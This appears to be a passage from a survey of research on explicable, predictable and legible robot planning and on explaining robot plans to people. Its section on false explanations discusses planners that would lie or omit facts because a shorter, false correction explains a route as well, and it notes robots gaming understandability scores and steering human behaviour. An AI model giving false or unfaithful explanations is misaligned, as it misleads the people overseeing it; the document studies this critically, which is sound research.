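### Distance from the expected plan

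If someone can write down the expected model, the robot can compute the plans that people expect and measure how far its own plan is from them. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for a simulated car and a delivery robot. They treat every plan that is optimal in the expected model as an expected plan, and they compare the robot's plan π with the closest of these, π′, in three ways.

The action distance compares the sets of actions A in the two plans:

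δ_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|

The causal link distance δ_C uses the same formula for causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact. The state distance goes through the two plans step by step:

δ_S = (1/n) · [Σ d(sₖ, s′ₖ) + n − n′], summed over k = 1, …, n′

Here n and n′ are the lengths of the longer and shorter plans, and d compares the facts in two states the same way δ_A compares actions. Each step of the longer plan that has no counterpart in the shorter one counts as a full difference of 1.

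One of the paper's examples shows why a single distance is not enough. To change lanes, a car makes three small moves to the left. People expect it to signal first, but in the inexplicable plan it signals afterwards. The two plans contain the same actions, so δ_A is 0. If a state records only the car's position and whether the light is on, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three actions and are identical after the last, so δ_S is 3/4.

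A statistical model trained on people's yes-or-no judgements uses the three distances to predict what share of a plan's actions people will mark as explicable. This predicted share guides the search, but it can fall as well as rise as actions are added. If a car turns into a parking space, parks and only then signals, its plan scores 2/2 after two actions and 2/3 after the third. A search that stops at the first complete plan may therefore miss a better one. Kulkarni and colleagues' "reconciliation search" always continues from the partial plan with the highest predicted share, and after finding a plan it keeps going until it has tried every plan without loops up to a cost limit. This is more thorough than the modified FF planner, which returns the first plan it finds, but it takes much more computation. It also judges a partial plan only by the actions so far, without a rough plan for the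 rest.

Ten people then scored plans for 13 new driving problems. The explicable plan got a higher average score than the cost-optimal one in all 13, and in six of them the two plans had the same cost. For the delivery robot, nine people scored plans for eight problems and again gave the explicable plans higher scores. The explicable plans had higher costs when there were drinks to deliver, because the robot made separate trips instead of carrying a cup next to electronic devices.

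### Plans whose ending people can guess

A person who works alongside a robot may care less about whether each action looks sensible than about what comes next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer all the others. The score is the probability of a correct guess:

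P_t = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | start, goal, a₁, …, aₜ)

To compute it, they assume that the observer expects the robot to act almost optimally. Cheap ways to finish are then more likely than expensive ones, and the score becomes

P_t = exp(−λ · cost of the actual remainder) / Σ exp(−λ · cost of each possible remainder)

λ represents how rational the observer thinks the robot is. At λ = 0, the observer considers every way to finish equally likely, so the score is one divided by the number of possibilities, like the predictability score of Chakraborti and colleagues. As λ grows, the observer increasingly expects the robot to choose the lowest-cost way to finish.

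Suppose the robot can start with action A or action B. After A, it can finish in three ways, with costs of 10, 10 and 11. With λ = 1, the observer guesses each of the two lowest-cost ways with a probability of only 0.42. After B, the costs are 10, 13 and 14, and the probability of the lowest-cost way is 0.94. A robot that plans for t = 1 chooses B, even if B itself has a higher cost than A.

In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues used a robot that had to visit five or six targets in any order. The shortest route often started in the middle of the targets and left several good orders for visiting the rest, while a slightly longer route that began at one end made the remaining order obvious. Adding up every possible way to finish the route takes too long when there are many targets, so they also tried including only the two shortest. For t = 1, this shortcut chose the same route as the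 full calculation in 242 of 270 layouts.

In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the remaining ones. They made the fewest mistakes when the robot had planned for the number of targets they saw, although when they saw two, the number of mistakes did not differ significantly between robots that planned for one and for two. The predicted probabilities of a correct guess correlated strongly with how often people guessed correctly (r = 0.87). Fisac and colleagues had picked layouts where they expected the method to give a large gain, so these results are close to a best case.

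The robot that planned for t = 2 often made such inefficient first two moves that it annoyed people. One complained that the robot "mostly starts out in the worst way". Even people who saw two targets liked it no better than the robot that planned for t = 1. Making the end of a plan predictable can thus make its beginning inexplicable. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted mixture of several values of t would work best.

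They then tested whether predictability helps people complete a task. Fourteen people used a smartphone to steer a toy robot, which had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before a larger autonomous robot did. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot planned for t = 1 than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred to work with it. The group was small, but this test measured success at a shared task, whereas participants in the blocks study only watched and judged.

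### Legible plans from ordinary planners

The methods so far assume that the observer knows the goal. Persiani and Hellström deal with an observer who has to work it out, such as a commander who follows a scouting robot on a map and does not know which room it is heading for. They measure how rational the observed actions π would be if the robot were pursuing goal g:

R(π, g) = cost of the best plan for g / cost of the best plan for g that includes π

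R is 1 if the actions lie on an optimal route to g, and it falls the more they lead away from it. The observer then gives each goal a probability in proportion to exp(R/τ), provided all goals seemed equally likely at first. A small τ represents an observer who draws firm conclusions from small detours.

For example, if the robot's first steps fit an optimal route to room A but double the cost of reaching room B, then R is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The observer gives A a probability of 0.73 when τ = 0.5 and more than 0.99 when τ = 0.1. A plan's legibility is how close these probabilities come to certainty about the true goal, averaged over all its steps.

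The method needs no special planner. An existing program generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal, a second calculation translates them into the expected model, and the robot picks the plan with the highest value of

legibility − γ · cost

where γ is the weight of the cost. It is plan selection again, with a score for legibility in place of one for labels.

Persiani and Hellström tried it on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four possible goals per problem. These are some of the results for an observer who sees every action, relative to the optimal plan:

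| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty for cost, plans in the blocks world became more than six times as long, because the robot could repeat loops of actions that pointed to its goal and each repetition raised the average legibility. At γ = 0.1, the extra cost disappeared almost everywhere, but so did nearly all the extra legibility. In the intrusion domain, legibility did not improve at all when the observer saw everything. A value of γ that works in one domain may therefore be useless in another.

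All of these gains are in legibility as calculated by the formula, and no people took part. A person who watches a robot repeat the same loop five times probably wouldn't become more certain of its goal each time, and might well conclude that it is stuck.

### When the observer sees only part of what happens

Robots disappear behind shelves and into other rooms. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, study a robot that knows what the observer can and cannot see. It keeps track of the observer's belief b, which is a probability for each possible situation, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the observer catches a glimpse of the robot or fails to see it. The actions may have uncertain outcomes. At every step, the robot receives a reward that depends on the belief:

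- **Legibility:** −‖b − b*‖, where b* is certainty about the true goal. With three equally likely goals, the reward is −0.82. At a probability of 0.9 for the true goal and 0.05 for each of the others, it is −0.12.
- **Explicability:** −b(ψ₀), where ψ₀ is the hypothesis that the robot is acting at random. This takes up the idea of Sreedharan and colleagues that a surprised observer falls back on "I do not know how this robot works".
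- **Predictability:** the probability that the observer correctly guesses the robot's next action or position, minus 1.

Lepers and colleagues ran the method in simulated mazes in which the observer could see only some of the cells. When the robot planned for legibility, it crossed the visible row at the cell that best fitted its goal instead of taking the nearest way through, and it went back to that cell several times to be seen again before moving on. If the observer noticed it only half the time, the robot took a longer path with more visible cells. When it planned for explicability, it went straight through a cell that suited all three goals, because it only had to look purposeful.

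To make its positions predictable, the robot took a detour that showed the observer early which way it was going. The observer would guess wrong about 2.5 times, compared with 8.4 times on the shortest route, where both figures count later mistakes slightly less. The detour made the journey roughly a third longer.

When the robot planned for predictable actions in the same maze, it scored well without ever reaching its goal. It stayed in a hidden corner and kept trying to move down. The observer believed it was somewhere else, where moving down made sense, and so predicted every action correctly. A small penalty for each move solved the problem. Like the loops in the blocks world, this is a reason never to optimise an understandability score on its own.

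The calculations are also demanding. The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Even the tests on small mazes had a time limit of one hour.

The methods also differ in where the expected model comes from and in how much the observer sees.

| Method | Does the observer know the goal? | What does the observer see? | Where does the expected model come from? | People in the final tests |
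|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Every action | Nobody writes one, and labels take its place | 13 |
| Distance from expected plans (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Yes | Every action | An expert writes it | 10 and 9 |
| t-predictability (Fisac and colleagues) | Yes | The first t actions | It is the robot model, with allowance for small errors | 200 and 14 |
| Legibility with ordinary planners (Persiani and Hellström) | No, but knows the options | All or some of the actions | The robot derives it from its own model | None |
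| Observer-aware planning (Lepers and colleagues) | Depends on the property | Glimpses | It is the robot's maze, with almost shortest routes | None |

The fourth column matters most for the dark room. A person who does not know about the damaged wheel has a different expected model from the robot's. If the robot used Fisac and colleagues' method with its own costs, it would assume that the person also assigns a high cost to trips across the room, and would conclude that they expect it to break the bulb.

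### Teams in which the person also acts

An observer who is also the robot's teammate changes the plan by responding to it. Zakershahrak and Zhang studied a robot that searches a damaged building while a person at a command centre tells it which room to visit next (Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, 2018, is a longer version of the same paper). The person has an old floor plan, and only the robot can detect which passages are blocked. If the robot takes a strange route, the person may watch it more closely and give new orders, which the robot then has to respond to.

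The robot therefore makes a joint plan that contains both its own actions and the person's. It still minimises cost plus α times distance, but the distance is now between two joint plans. The robot's version relies on its own model and an estimate of the person's, while the person's version relies on their own model and the model they expect the robot to have. The models can now be wrong in two places, so the robot monitors what the person does. When the plan calls for a human action, the robot waits for the person to act and replans from the new state if they do something else. When it labels the new plan, it includes everything the team has already done so that later actions keep their context.

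On four test problems, 82.0% of the actions in these joint plans were explicable, compared with 67.2% for ordinary FF and 81.1% for plans produced when real people directed the robot. Zakershahrak and Zhang conclude that their plans are close to what people expect. They give the difference from the human plans as 0.1%, but it is 0.9 percentage points. The results differed from those of ordinary FF on only two of the four problems.

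The scoring also favoured their method, because it counted every human action in the joint plans as explicable. A planner can raise such a score by having the person give more orders, even if the person would rather give fewer. Zakershahrak and Zhang left it to later experiments to test whether the plans make a team faster or reduce the person's workload.

### Expectations that change

All of these methods except the observer-aware one treat what the observer knows about the robot as fixed. But if people see a robot fly, they will expect it to fly again, as Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out. Their "active explicable planning" takes into account what people will learn while they watch. The score for a plan with T actions is

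E(π) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M P(action t is expected | M) · bₜ(M)

where M runs over the possible expected models and bₜ(M) is the probability that the person holds model M at step t. The robot maximises this score minus a weighted cost.

In one example, a robot has to fetch four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. It is sensitive to heat, but its supervisor doesn't know this and expects it to take the shortest route. If the robot starts by avoiding a long corridor next to the fire, the supervisor may realise that it has to stay away from heat. A later detour around a second fire then makes sense to the supervisor.

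Suppose the supervisor at first thinks heat is as likely to harm the robot as not. The later detour has a probability of 0.8 if heat is harmful and 0.1 if it isn't, so its expected score is 0.45. If the first detour has raised the probability that heat is harmful to 0.9, the later detour's score rises to 0.73. The most efficient plan, by contrast, avoids the long corridor but then takes a short passage right beside a fire. The gain in efficiency is slight, and the plan contradicts what the supervisor has just learned.

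Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people who monitored a taxi. The taxi had to pick up four of eight guests, and the guests further away paid double. The participants knew it was early morning and assumed traffic was light, but it was heavy. Each person saw one of three plans.

| Plan | Payoff | Score E |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable, with fixed expectations | −2.4 | 0.161 |
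| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The explicable plan collected all four distant guests, as people would expect in light traffic, and lost money. The active plan collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones. It kept most of the payoff, and people who saw it correctly concluded that traffic was heavy. Those who saw the optimal plan gave mixed answers because it alternated between nearby and distant guests.

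People who saw the explicable plan became more convinced of their mistaken belief that traffic was light, because the taxi did what they expected. This is a serious objection to explicability with a fixed expected model, since a robot that always hides the difference between the two models gives people no chance to correct theirs.

The evidence that people found the active plan easier to follow is weaker. They reported a lower workload with the active plan than with the optimal plan (p = 0.016), but the difference from the explicable plan was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The method also needs a complete list of the expected models a person might have. In a simulated blocks world, four possible misunderstandings produced 2⁴ = 16 models, and ten would produce 1,024.

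#### Many encounters instead of one

Expectations also change from one encounter to the next. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes models in which a person has a hidden trait, such as a driving style, that depends on everything the robot has done so far. If an autonomous car merges in front of an aggressive driver, that driver may drive more defensively the next time. A robot with such a model can predict how people will adapt to it, but it can also choose actions that push them towards behaviour that serves the robot's goals.

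In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) consider how surprise changes when a robot repeats a task. An odd detour will probably surprise someone more the first time they see it than the tenth. They represent this with a discount factor γ. At γ = 0.8, ten repetitions in front of the same person add up to about 4.5 times the surprise of the first, instead of 10 times. The robot, however, incurs the full extra cost of an explicable plan every time. The case for such plans therefore weakens the longer the same people work with a robot, but stays strong where the observers keep changing.

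An alternative is to change the surroundings once. In a restaurant, guests expect the robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go around them. If the owner puts up two barriers, the guests expect the longer route too, and the robot's most efficient plan becomes explicable. The planner weighs the cost of the barriers against how much the robot's plans surprise guests and how much effort they take over the whole period. It has to include the robot's effort because otherwise it could choose a change that makes the robot explicable but useless, such as locking it in a cage.

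The value of γ for real people is unknown. *Dynamic Bayesian Network Modelling of User Affect and Perceptions* (2021), a study of a robot that coached people in mindfulness, notes that very few studies of people and robots go beyond a single session. It also cites a study in which people's initial unease about a robot decreased significantly by the end of a short game. First impressions may therefore be a poor guide to what people expect after a month. Someone who watched the block-stacking robot every day might work out that some blocks are heavier than others and then understand the optimal plan. But a robot whose planner was trained on first impressions would keep lifting the heavy blocks until someone collected new labels.

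## Explaining a plan that people did not expect

Explicable planning fails when a robot cannot carry out any of the plans that people expect, or when all of those plans cost too much. For example, a rescue robot cannot follow the route its commander expects if part of the route has collapsed. The taxi in Hanni and Zhang's experiment lost money when it did what people expected. In such cases, the robot can keep its own plan and explain it.

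### Correcting the expected model

Earlier planning programs explained their plans in terms of their own model, which helps an engineer who knows that model but few other people. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a "soliloquy". Their alternative is model reconciliation, which means finding the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the expected model. Each correction changes one item, such as a fact about the initial state, a precondition or a cost, and it has to agree with the robot model. If M is the expected model after the corrections, they fully explain the plan π when

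cost of π in M = cost of the cheapest plan in M

Suppose a robot has to fetch a first-aid kit from the far end of a building. A person expects the robot to take 5 steps through the corridor, but it takes 8 steps around the courtyard. The robot's model and the person's model differ about the corridor and the lift.

| Route | Expected model | Expected model after "the corridor is blocked" | Robot model |
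|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | impossible | impossible |
| Courtyard | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lift | 10 | 10 | impossible |

The robot needs to say only that the corridor is blocked, which rules out the one shorter route and makes the courtyard the best choice. It does not have to mention that the lift is out of order, because the lift route was never better than the courtyard. If the person also believed there was a 6-step route through a side door that is actually locked, the robot would have to correct that belief too. Otherwise, the person would accept that the corridor is blocked but wonder why the robot did not use the door.

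The same method can explain the robot's choice in the dark room. If the robot tells the person that any trip across the room costs 10, the cost of the switch plan rises to 11 and that of the blinds plan to 12, so breaking the bulb, which costs 5, is the best plan in the expected model too. The explanation doesn't prevent the robot from breaking the bulb, so it is most useful before the robot acts, when the person can still add "keep the bulb intact" to the goal.

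To find the smallest set of corrections, the program starts from the expected model and tries one correction, then two, and so on. For each corrected model, it checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. Ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. In a simulated blocks world, Chakraborti and colleagues needed between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations were short in the blocks world, with two or three corrections out of ten, and in a rover domain, with one or two, but in a logistics domain they included at least four of the five differences.

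A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If a person knows none of this, "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain why the robot tucks its arm first. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. The robot could instead explain that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This explanation is longer, but it still holds if the person learns about the remaining differences. In the blocks world, explanations of this kind took three to five corrections.

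#### Do people explain plans this way?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 students to play the robot. Each student explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. The 12 students with no limit on information mostly marked every difference. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimal explanations like the algorithm's. People therefore seem to give minimal explanations when they must limit what they communicate, but not by default.

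Many participants also added written comments, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, possibly because a correction leaves the reasoning to the listener. Model reconciliation assumes that someone who hears "the corridor is blocked" can work out that the courtyard is the next-best route, which is harder with thirty routes than with three. The method also assumes that the robot already has the expected model. There may also be several minimal explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, people do not find them equally valuable even when they are equivalent in theory.

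### Choosing between an expected plan and an explanation

Explanations have costs as well. A rescue robot may have little bandwidth, and its commander may have little time to listen. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, therefore built a planner, MEGA, that chooses the plan and its explanation together. An earlier version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2018), gives the quantity that the planner minimises as

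|E| + α · (cost of π in the robot model − lowest possible cost in the robot model)

where |E| is the number of corrections. The robot must be able to carry out the plan π, and π must be optimal in the expected model after the corrections. The weight α works the opposite way from the α of Zhang and colleagues. Here, a high α makes the robot keep its cheapest plan and explain it, while a low α makes it do what people expect.

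In one example, a robot in a damaged building has to photograph a location, but rubble blocks the route its commander expects it to take. The most efficient plan goes through passages opened by the collapse, and explaining it takes three corrections. The robot can also clear some of the rubble and stay closer to the expected route, which is less efficient but takes only one correction to explain. Every workable plan needs some explanation, so a planner that optimizes only for explicability cannot finish the job properly.

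MEGA searches through models in the following way:

1. Start with the expected model and no corrections.
2. Find the plans that are optimal in the current model. From those that the robot can carry out, take the one with the lowest cost in the robot model and calculate the objective.
3. Remember the plan and explanation with the lowest value so far.
4. If an optimal plan in the current model is also optimal in the robot model, stop and return the remembered pair. Otherwise, create new models by adding one more correction, and continue with the model that has the fewest corrections.

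The planner can safely stop in step 4 because the extra cost has reached zero and all remaining models need at least as many corrections. It can also reuse the search if α changes, for example because the radio link gets worse. The explanation is ready before anyone asks for it, but planning takes longer. For a simulated bartending robot, an approximate version of MEGA took 2 to 45 seconds with two differences between the models and 16 to 93 minutes with ten.

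The planner's effect on explanations and costs is clear from the averages in a mock rescue task:

| Type of plan | Corrections | Cost in the robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

If one problem had exactly these values, the balanced plan would score 1 + 3α, the optimal plan 2.5, and the explicable plan 10.5α. The balanced plan would have the lowest score for any α between about 0.13 and 0.5.

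Twenty-seven people played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was optimal, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for each explanation. They asked for explanations of balanced and optimal plans about equally often, as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati had predicted, because both kinds look wrong on the outdated map. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but does not stop people from asking for one. Only 12 responses were to balanced plans, too few to establish that the rates are equal.

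People also asked about almost a third of the explicable plans, which were optimal on their own map, and did not ask about 20–25% of the plans that were suboptimal on it. They evidently could not always tell which route was best. The objective does not include the effort of working this out, and the researchers suggest adding it. Participants also fell into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, so a robot might have to learn a suitable α for each person.

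### Saying what an action is for

A robot can also announce its intention without changing its plan or correcting the expected model. *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming* (Gong and Zhang, 2018) uses task labels to decide when the robot should speak and what it should say.

They give the example of a person who asks for coffee and sees the robot go to a locker in the living room. The person has no label for this action until the robot comes back with the coffee maker, and then it clearly belongs to "make coffee". To capture this, Gong and Zhang replace the linear-chain conditional random field with a skip-chain version:

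P(L | π) = (1/Z) · ∏ Ψ(lₜ, lₜ₋₁, π) · ∏ Ψ(lᵤ, lᵥ, π)

The first product covers neighbouring labels. The second covers pairs made up of an unlabelled action u and another action v whose task the robot could announce. Z has the same role as in the linear-chain formula.

The robot predicts the labels for its whole plan and looks for an action without one. It then tries announcements at up to three points before that action. Each announcement can name the tasks of up to three actions that follow it. For each candidate, the robot fixes the announced labels in the model, as if the person already knew them, and calculates the probability that all remaining actions receive a label. This probability is the candidate's score. For example, if the labellings that cover every remaining action have a total probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.1, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The robot picks the announcement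 with the highest score and puts it into a template such as "I will [action] in order to achieve [task]". If no announcement helps, it only names the action.

Gong and Zhang tested this online with a simulated robot maid that had to make coffee and clean a bathroom. Participants did not know where the keys and equipment were. Two groups of 20 people each judged 16 scenarios and marked any action that seemed questionable. Each plan included an average of 1.75 random actions that participants were supposed to catch. The group without announcements marked an average of 3.03 actions per plan, and the group with them marked 2.48. If both groups caught every random action, announcements reduced the number of useful actions wrongly questioned from 1.28 to 0.73 per plan, or by 43%.

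The published averages do not separate random actions from useful ones. Announcements might have lowered the average by making people more trusting in general, so that they let more random actions pass. The experiment also did not include a robot that announced every action or one that spoke at random moments. It is evidence that announcements reduce criticism, but it does not show that the skip-chain model chose the right moment or the right words.

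### When to explain and what to include

More recent studies have asked people directly what explanations they want. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, from July 2025, gave 33 participants written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, the robot has to load used cups into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale, and each additional point multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The fitted equation implies that about 42% of people would want one at the lowest level of surprise and 99% at the highest. Surprise is therefore a good trigger for an explanation, but a robot that explained its actions only when people were surprised would leave out some people who want an explanation.

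Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same facts and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The best-rated kind of explanation would tell the user that the dishwasher door is closed. This closely resembles model reconciliation, in which the robot picks out the fact the person doesn't know. Explanations that give the overall goal were rated low, which is a problem for Gong and Zhang's template. A person who asked for a clean bathroom learns little from "I will go to the bedroom in order to clean the bathroom", and would probably rather hear that the key is in the bedroom.

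The robots in this study follow the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program tracks the robot's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. For each action, the robot stores a list of actions that the user expects to come next. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it. It builds the explanation from the conditions that led to the current intention and the actions up to the first one that will change any of those conditions. The method is simple enough to run during normal operation, but the list ignores context. Once the robot has explained why it goes to the dishwasher first, it will not explain this again, even if it next goes there because of a leak. The algorithms ran in a simulated household, and the participants did not test them.

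#### Which part of the plan to tell first

If the listener does not know the robot's goal, the order of the explanation makes a large difference. A robot would usually list its actions from first to last, but Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, published in November, let it start with the actions that tell the listener most. They measure how much a statement o raises the probability that the listener gives to the robot's actual plan π and beliefs b:

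gain = log P(π, b | o) − log P(π, b)

Suppose a listener considers four plans equally likely. "I will go to the central corridor" fits all four, so each plan's probability stays at 1/4 and the gain is 0. "I will exit from the bottom door" fits only one, so that plan's probability rises to 1 and the gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Ten people then watched a simulated warehouse robot that had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. After hearing 20% of the plan, or about two actions, they guessed which of three goals was right 85% of the time. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot listed its actions in reverse order, and almost all of it when the robot listed them from first to last. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014).

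The test favoured the new method because the most informative actions were nearly always the goal itself, either picking up an object or leaving by a door. A robot that stated its goal in one sentence might have done just as well. The experiment also did not test whether people understood why the robot took its route, which is what the commander with the outdated map wants to know.

#### What people expect from different robots

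A robot's appearance also has a small effect on the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (December 2025), Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a plain machine with a gripper, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect for ten household actions, which produced 1,800 answers.

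Kopecka and Such classified 64% of the answers for the machine as anthropomorphic, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. They defined the term broadly, counting "The fridge was empty" because the robot must have perceived it, and "to keep the plant healthy" because it expresses a desire. Answers that mentioned sensors or scanning were most common for the machine, and people were less likely to expect a humanlike robot to say that the user had told it to do something.

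The correlation between humanlike appearance and anthropomorphic explanations was weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They showed only one robot at each level of humanlike appearance, so some other feature of the three pictures could explain the correlation. Designers probably do not need a separate style of explanation for each type of body. It is unclear whether the explanations people expect would also be the most useful to them, because Kopecka and Such did not ask.

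### Explanations that are false

The main objection to this approach is that a person can accept a false explanation. If the robot says "the corridor is blocked", the courtyard becomes the best route in the expected model even if the corridor is clear. The test for a complete explanation only checks that the plan follows from the corrected model. Model reconciliation guards against lies with a separate rule that every correction must agree with the robot model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could generate explanations that contradict its own model.

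A planner might even have a reason to lie, since a lie can be shorter than the truth. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescuer who takes a winding route through a building after an earthquake. A truthful explanation would have to mention several heaps of rubble. The false statement that one door is blocked explains the route just as well and uses less bandwidth. A planner that minimises the number of corrections would choose the lie if its designers allowed it.

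Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people whether such a lie was acceptable. The participants imagined lying to a human teammate, judged a robot that lied to a human, or imagined lying to a robot. Many approved, including about 60% of those with a robot teammate. The approval disappeared when they heard that the teammate would probably find out, except in the group that lied to a robot. Across all the scenarios, which also included other kinds of manipulation, opinions split into two camps, with few people in between.

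These answers cannot settle whether robots should lie, because no participant was lied to and the questions already justified the lie by saying that untrue information served its purpose more effectively. People changed their minds when asked about the lie being found out, which suggests that they do not expect the deceived teammate to agree. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also discuss white lies in medicine, where the benefit depends on patients' trust and each discovered deception damages that trust. A robot that works with the same people every day has the same problem, because once they catch it in one lie, its true explanations also lose their value.

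Some explanations mislead without containing a false statement. In the same study, the rescuer could truthfully say that two parts of the building had no connection in the upper half of the map, although this had played no part in choosing the route. Even with a human teammate, only 15% of participants objected. Such an explanation is not faithful, and it could mislead someone predicting what the robot will do in another building. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a minimal explanation may be a lie by omission. The robot that fetches the first-aid kit has no reason to mention the lift, so the person still believes that the lift works and may send an injured colleague there.

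#### How a listener could check an explanation

To check a robot's explanation, a person needs evidence from another source. Evidence is easiest to get when the robot names a specific fact about its surroundings, because the person can, for example, look into a corridor or check a camera. A fact about the robot, such as how much harder it is to drive with a damaged wheel, is more difficult to verify. The person would need a repair record or a measurement of the motor's power use.

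People can also ask about an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person's question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If the person asks, "Why didn't you take the corridor?", the planner looks for the best plan that uses the corridor. If the corridor is open, a planner with accurate facts returns the 5-step route, which exposes the lie. But if the planner uses the same false fact, it will repeat the lie. The answer has to come from the model the robot used to make the plan, so the robot should store a copy of it at that time, where the program that writes the explanations cannot change it. A second planner could then check both the plan and the alternative.

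Many robots cannot yet answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine typical ways of representing a robot's knowledge for explanations, and only three of them support such questions. The paper also proposes that robots should learn from explanations that have been validated by sharing them with people. This is risky if validation only means that a person accepted the explanation. A robot with a faulty sensor might wrongly conclude that the corridor is blocked, convince a person who has not looked, and then store the mistake as confirmed knowledge.

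## What operators gain from seeing a labelled plan

The people in the block-stacking study only watched a robot and judged its plans. An operator also gives the robot goals, supervises it and can stop it. A labelled plan is therefore useful to an operator if it helps them give better orders and intervene at the right moments. Operators can feel better informed without making better decisions, so experiments have to measure the two separately.

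### Calling a play

In the playbook approach, the operator gives the task label as a command, so nobody has to infer it. The name comes from team sports, where players learn set plays in advance and a coach only has to call one by name. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that delegating work to a machine this way requires the supervisor and the machine to share a hierarchical task model, which breaks each task into smaller tasks and finally into actions.

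For example, the operator of the rover might call the STORE play, which consists of driving to a resource, loading it, driving to the storage area and unloading it. The planner chooses the resource and the route. An operator who cares about the details can name the resource, give part of the route, forbid the rover to pass through l1, or specify that saving power matters more than saving time. They can hand over the whole task on one occasion and only the choice of route on the next. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a machine's "level of automation" as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks.

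The operator chose the label, so it can't be a wrong guess about what the robot is doing. But the operator may still misunderstand how the robot is allowed to do it. An operator may choose "darken the room" without knowing that the play allows the robot to break the bulb. The shared task model prevents this only if it states which methods the robot may use, so someone still has to write down part of the expected model.

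*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equally large team. They directed the robots by calling plays, setting waypoints manually, or both. The flexible interface, which offered both kinds of control, improved performance. Offering both makes sense because a play is only useful in situations its designers thought of. However, these experiments tested how people give commands, and an operator who can call a play may still be unable to judge the plan the robot makes from it.

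### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information an operator may need into three levels. The model builds on the theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive their surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next. The dark room example shows what each level adds.

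| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed actions | Darken the room by breaking the bulb |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | A damaged wheel makes the trip to the switch cost more than breaking the bulb |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | The room will be dark and the bulb destroyed |

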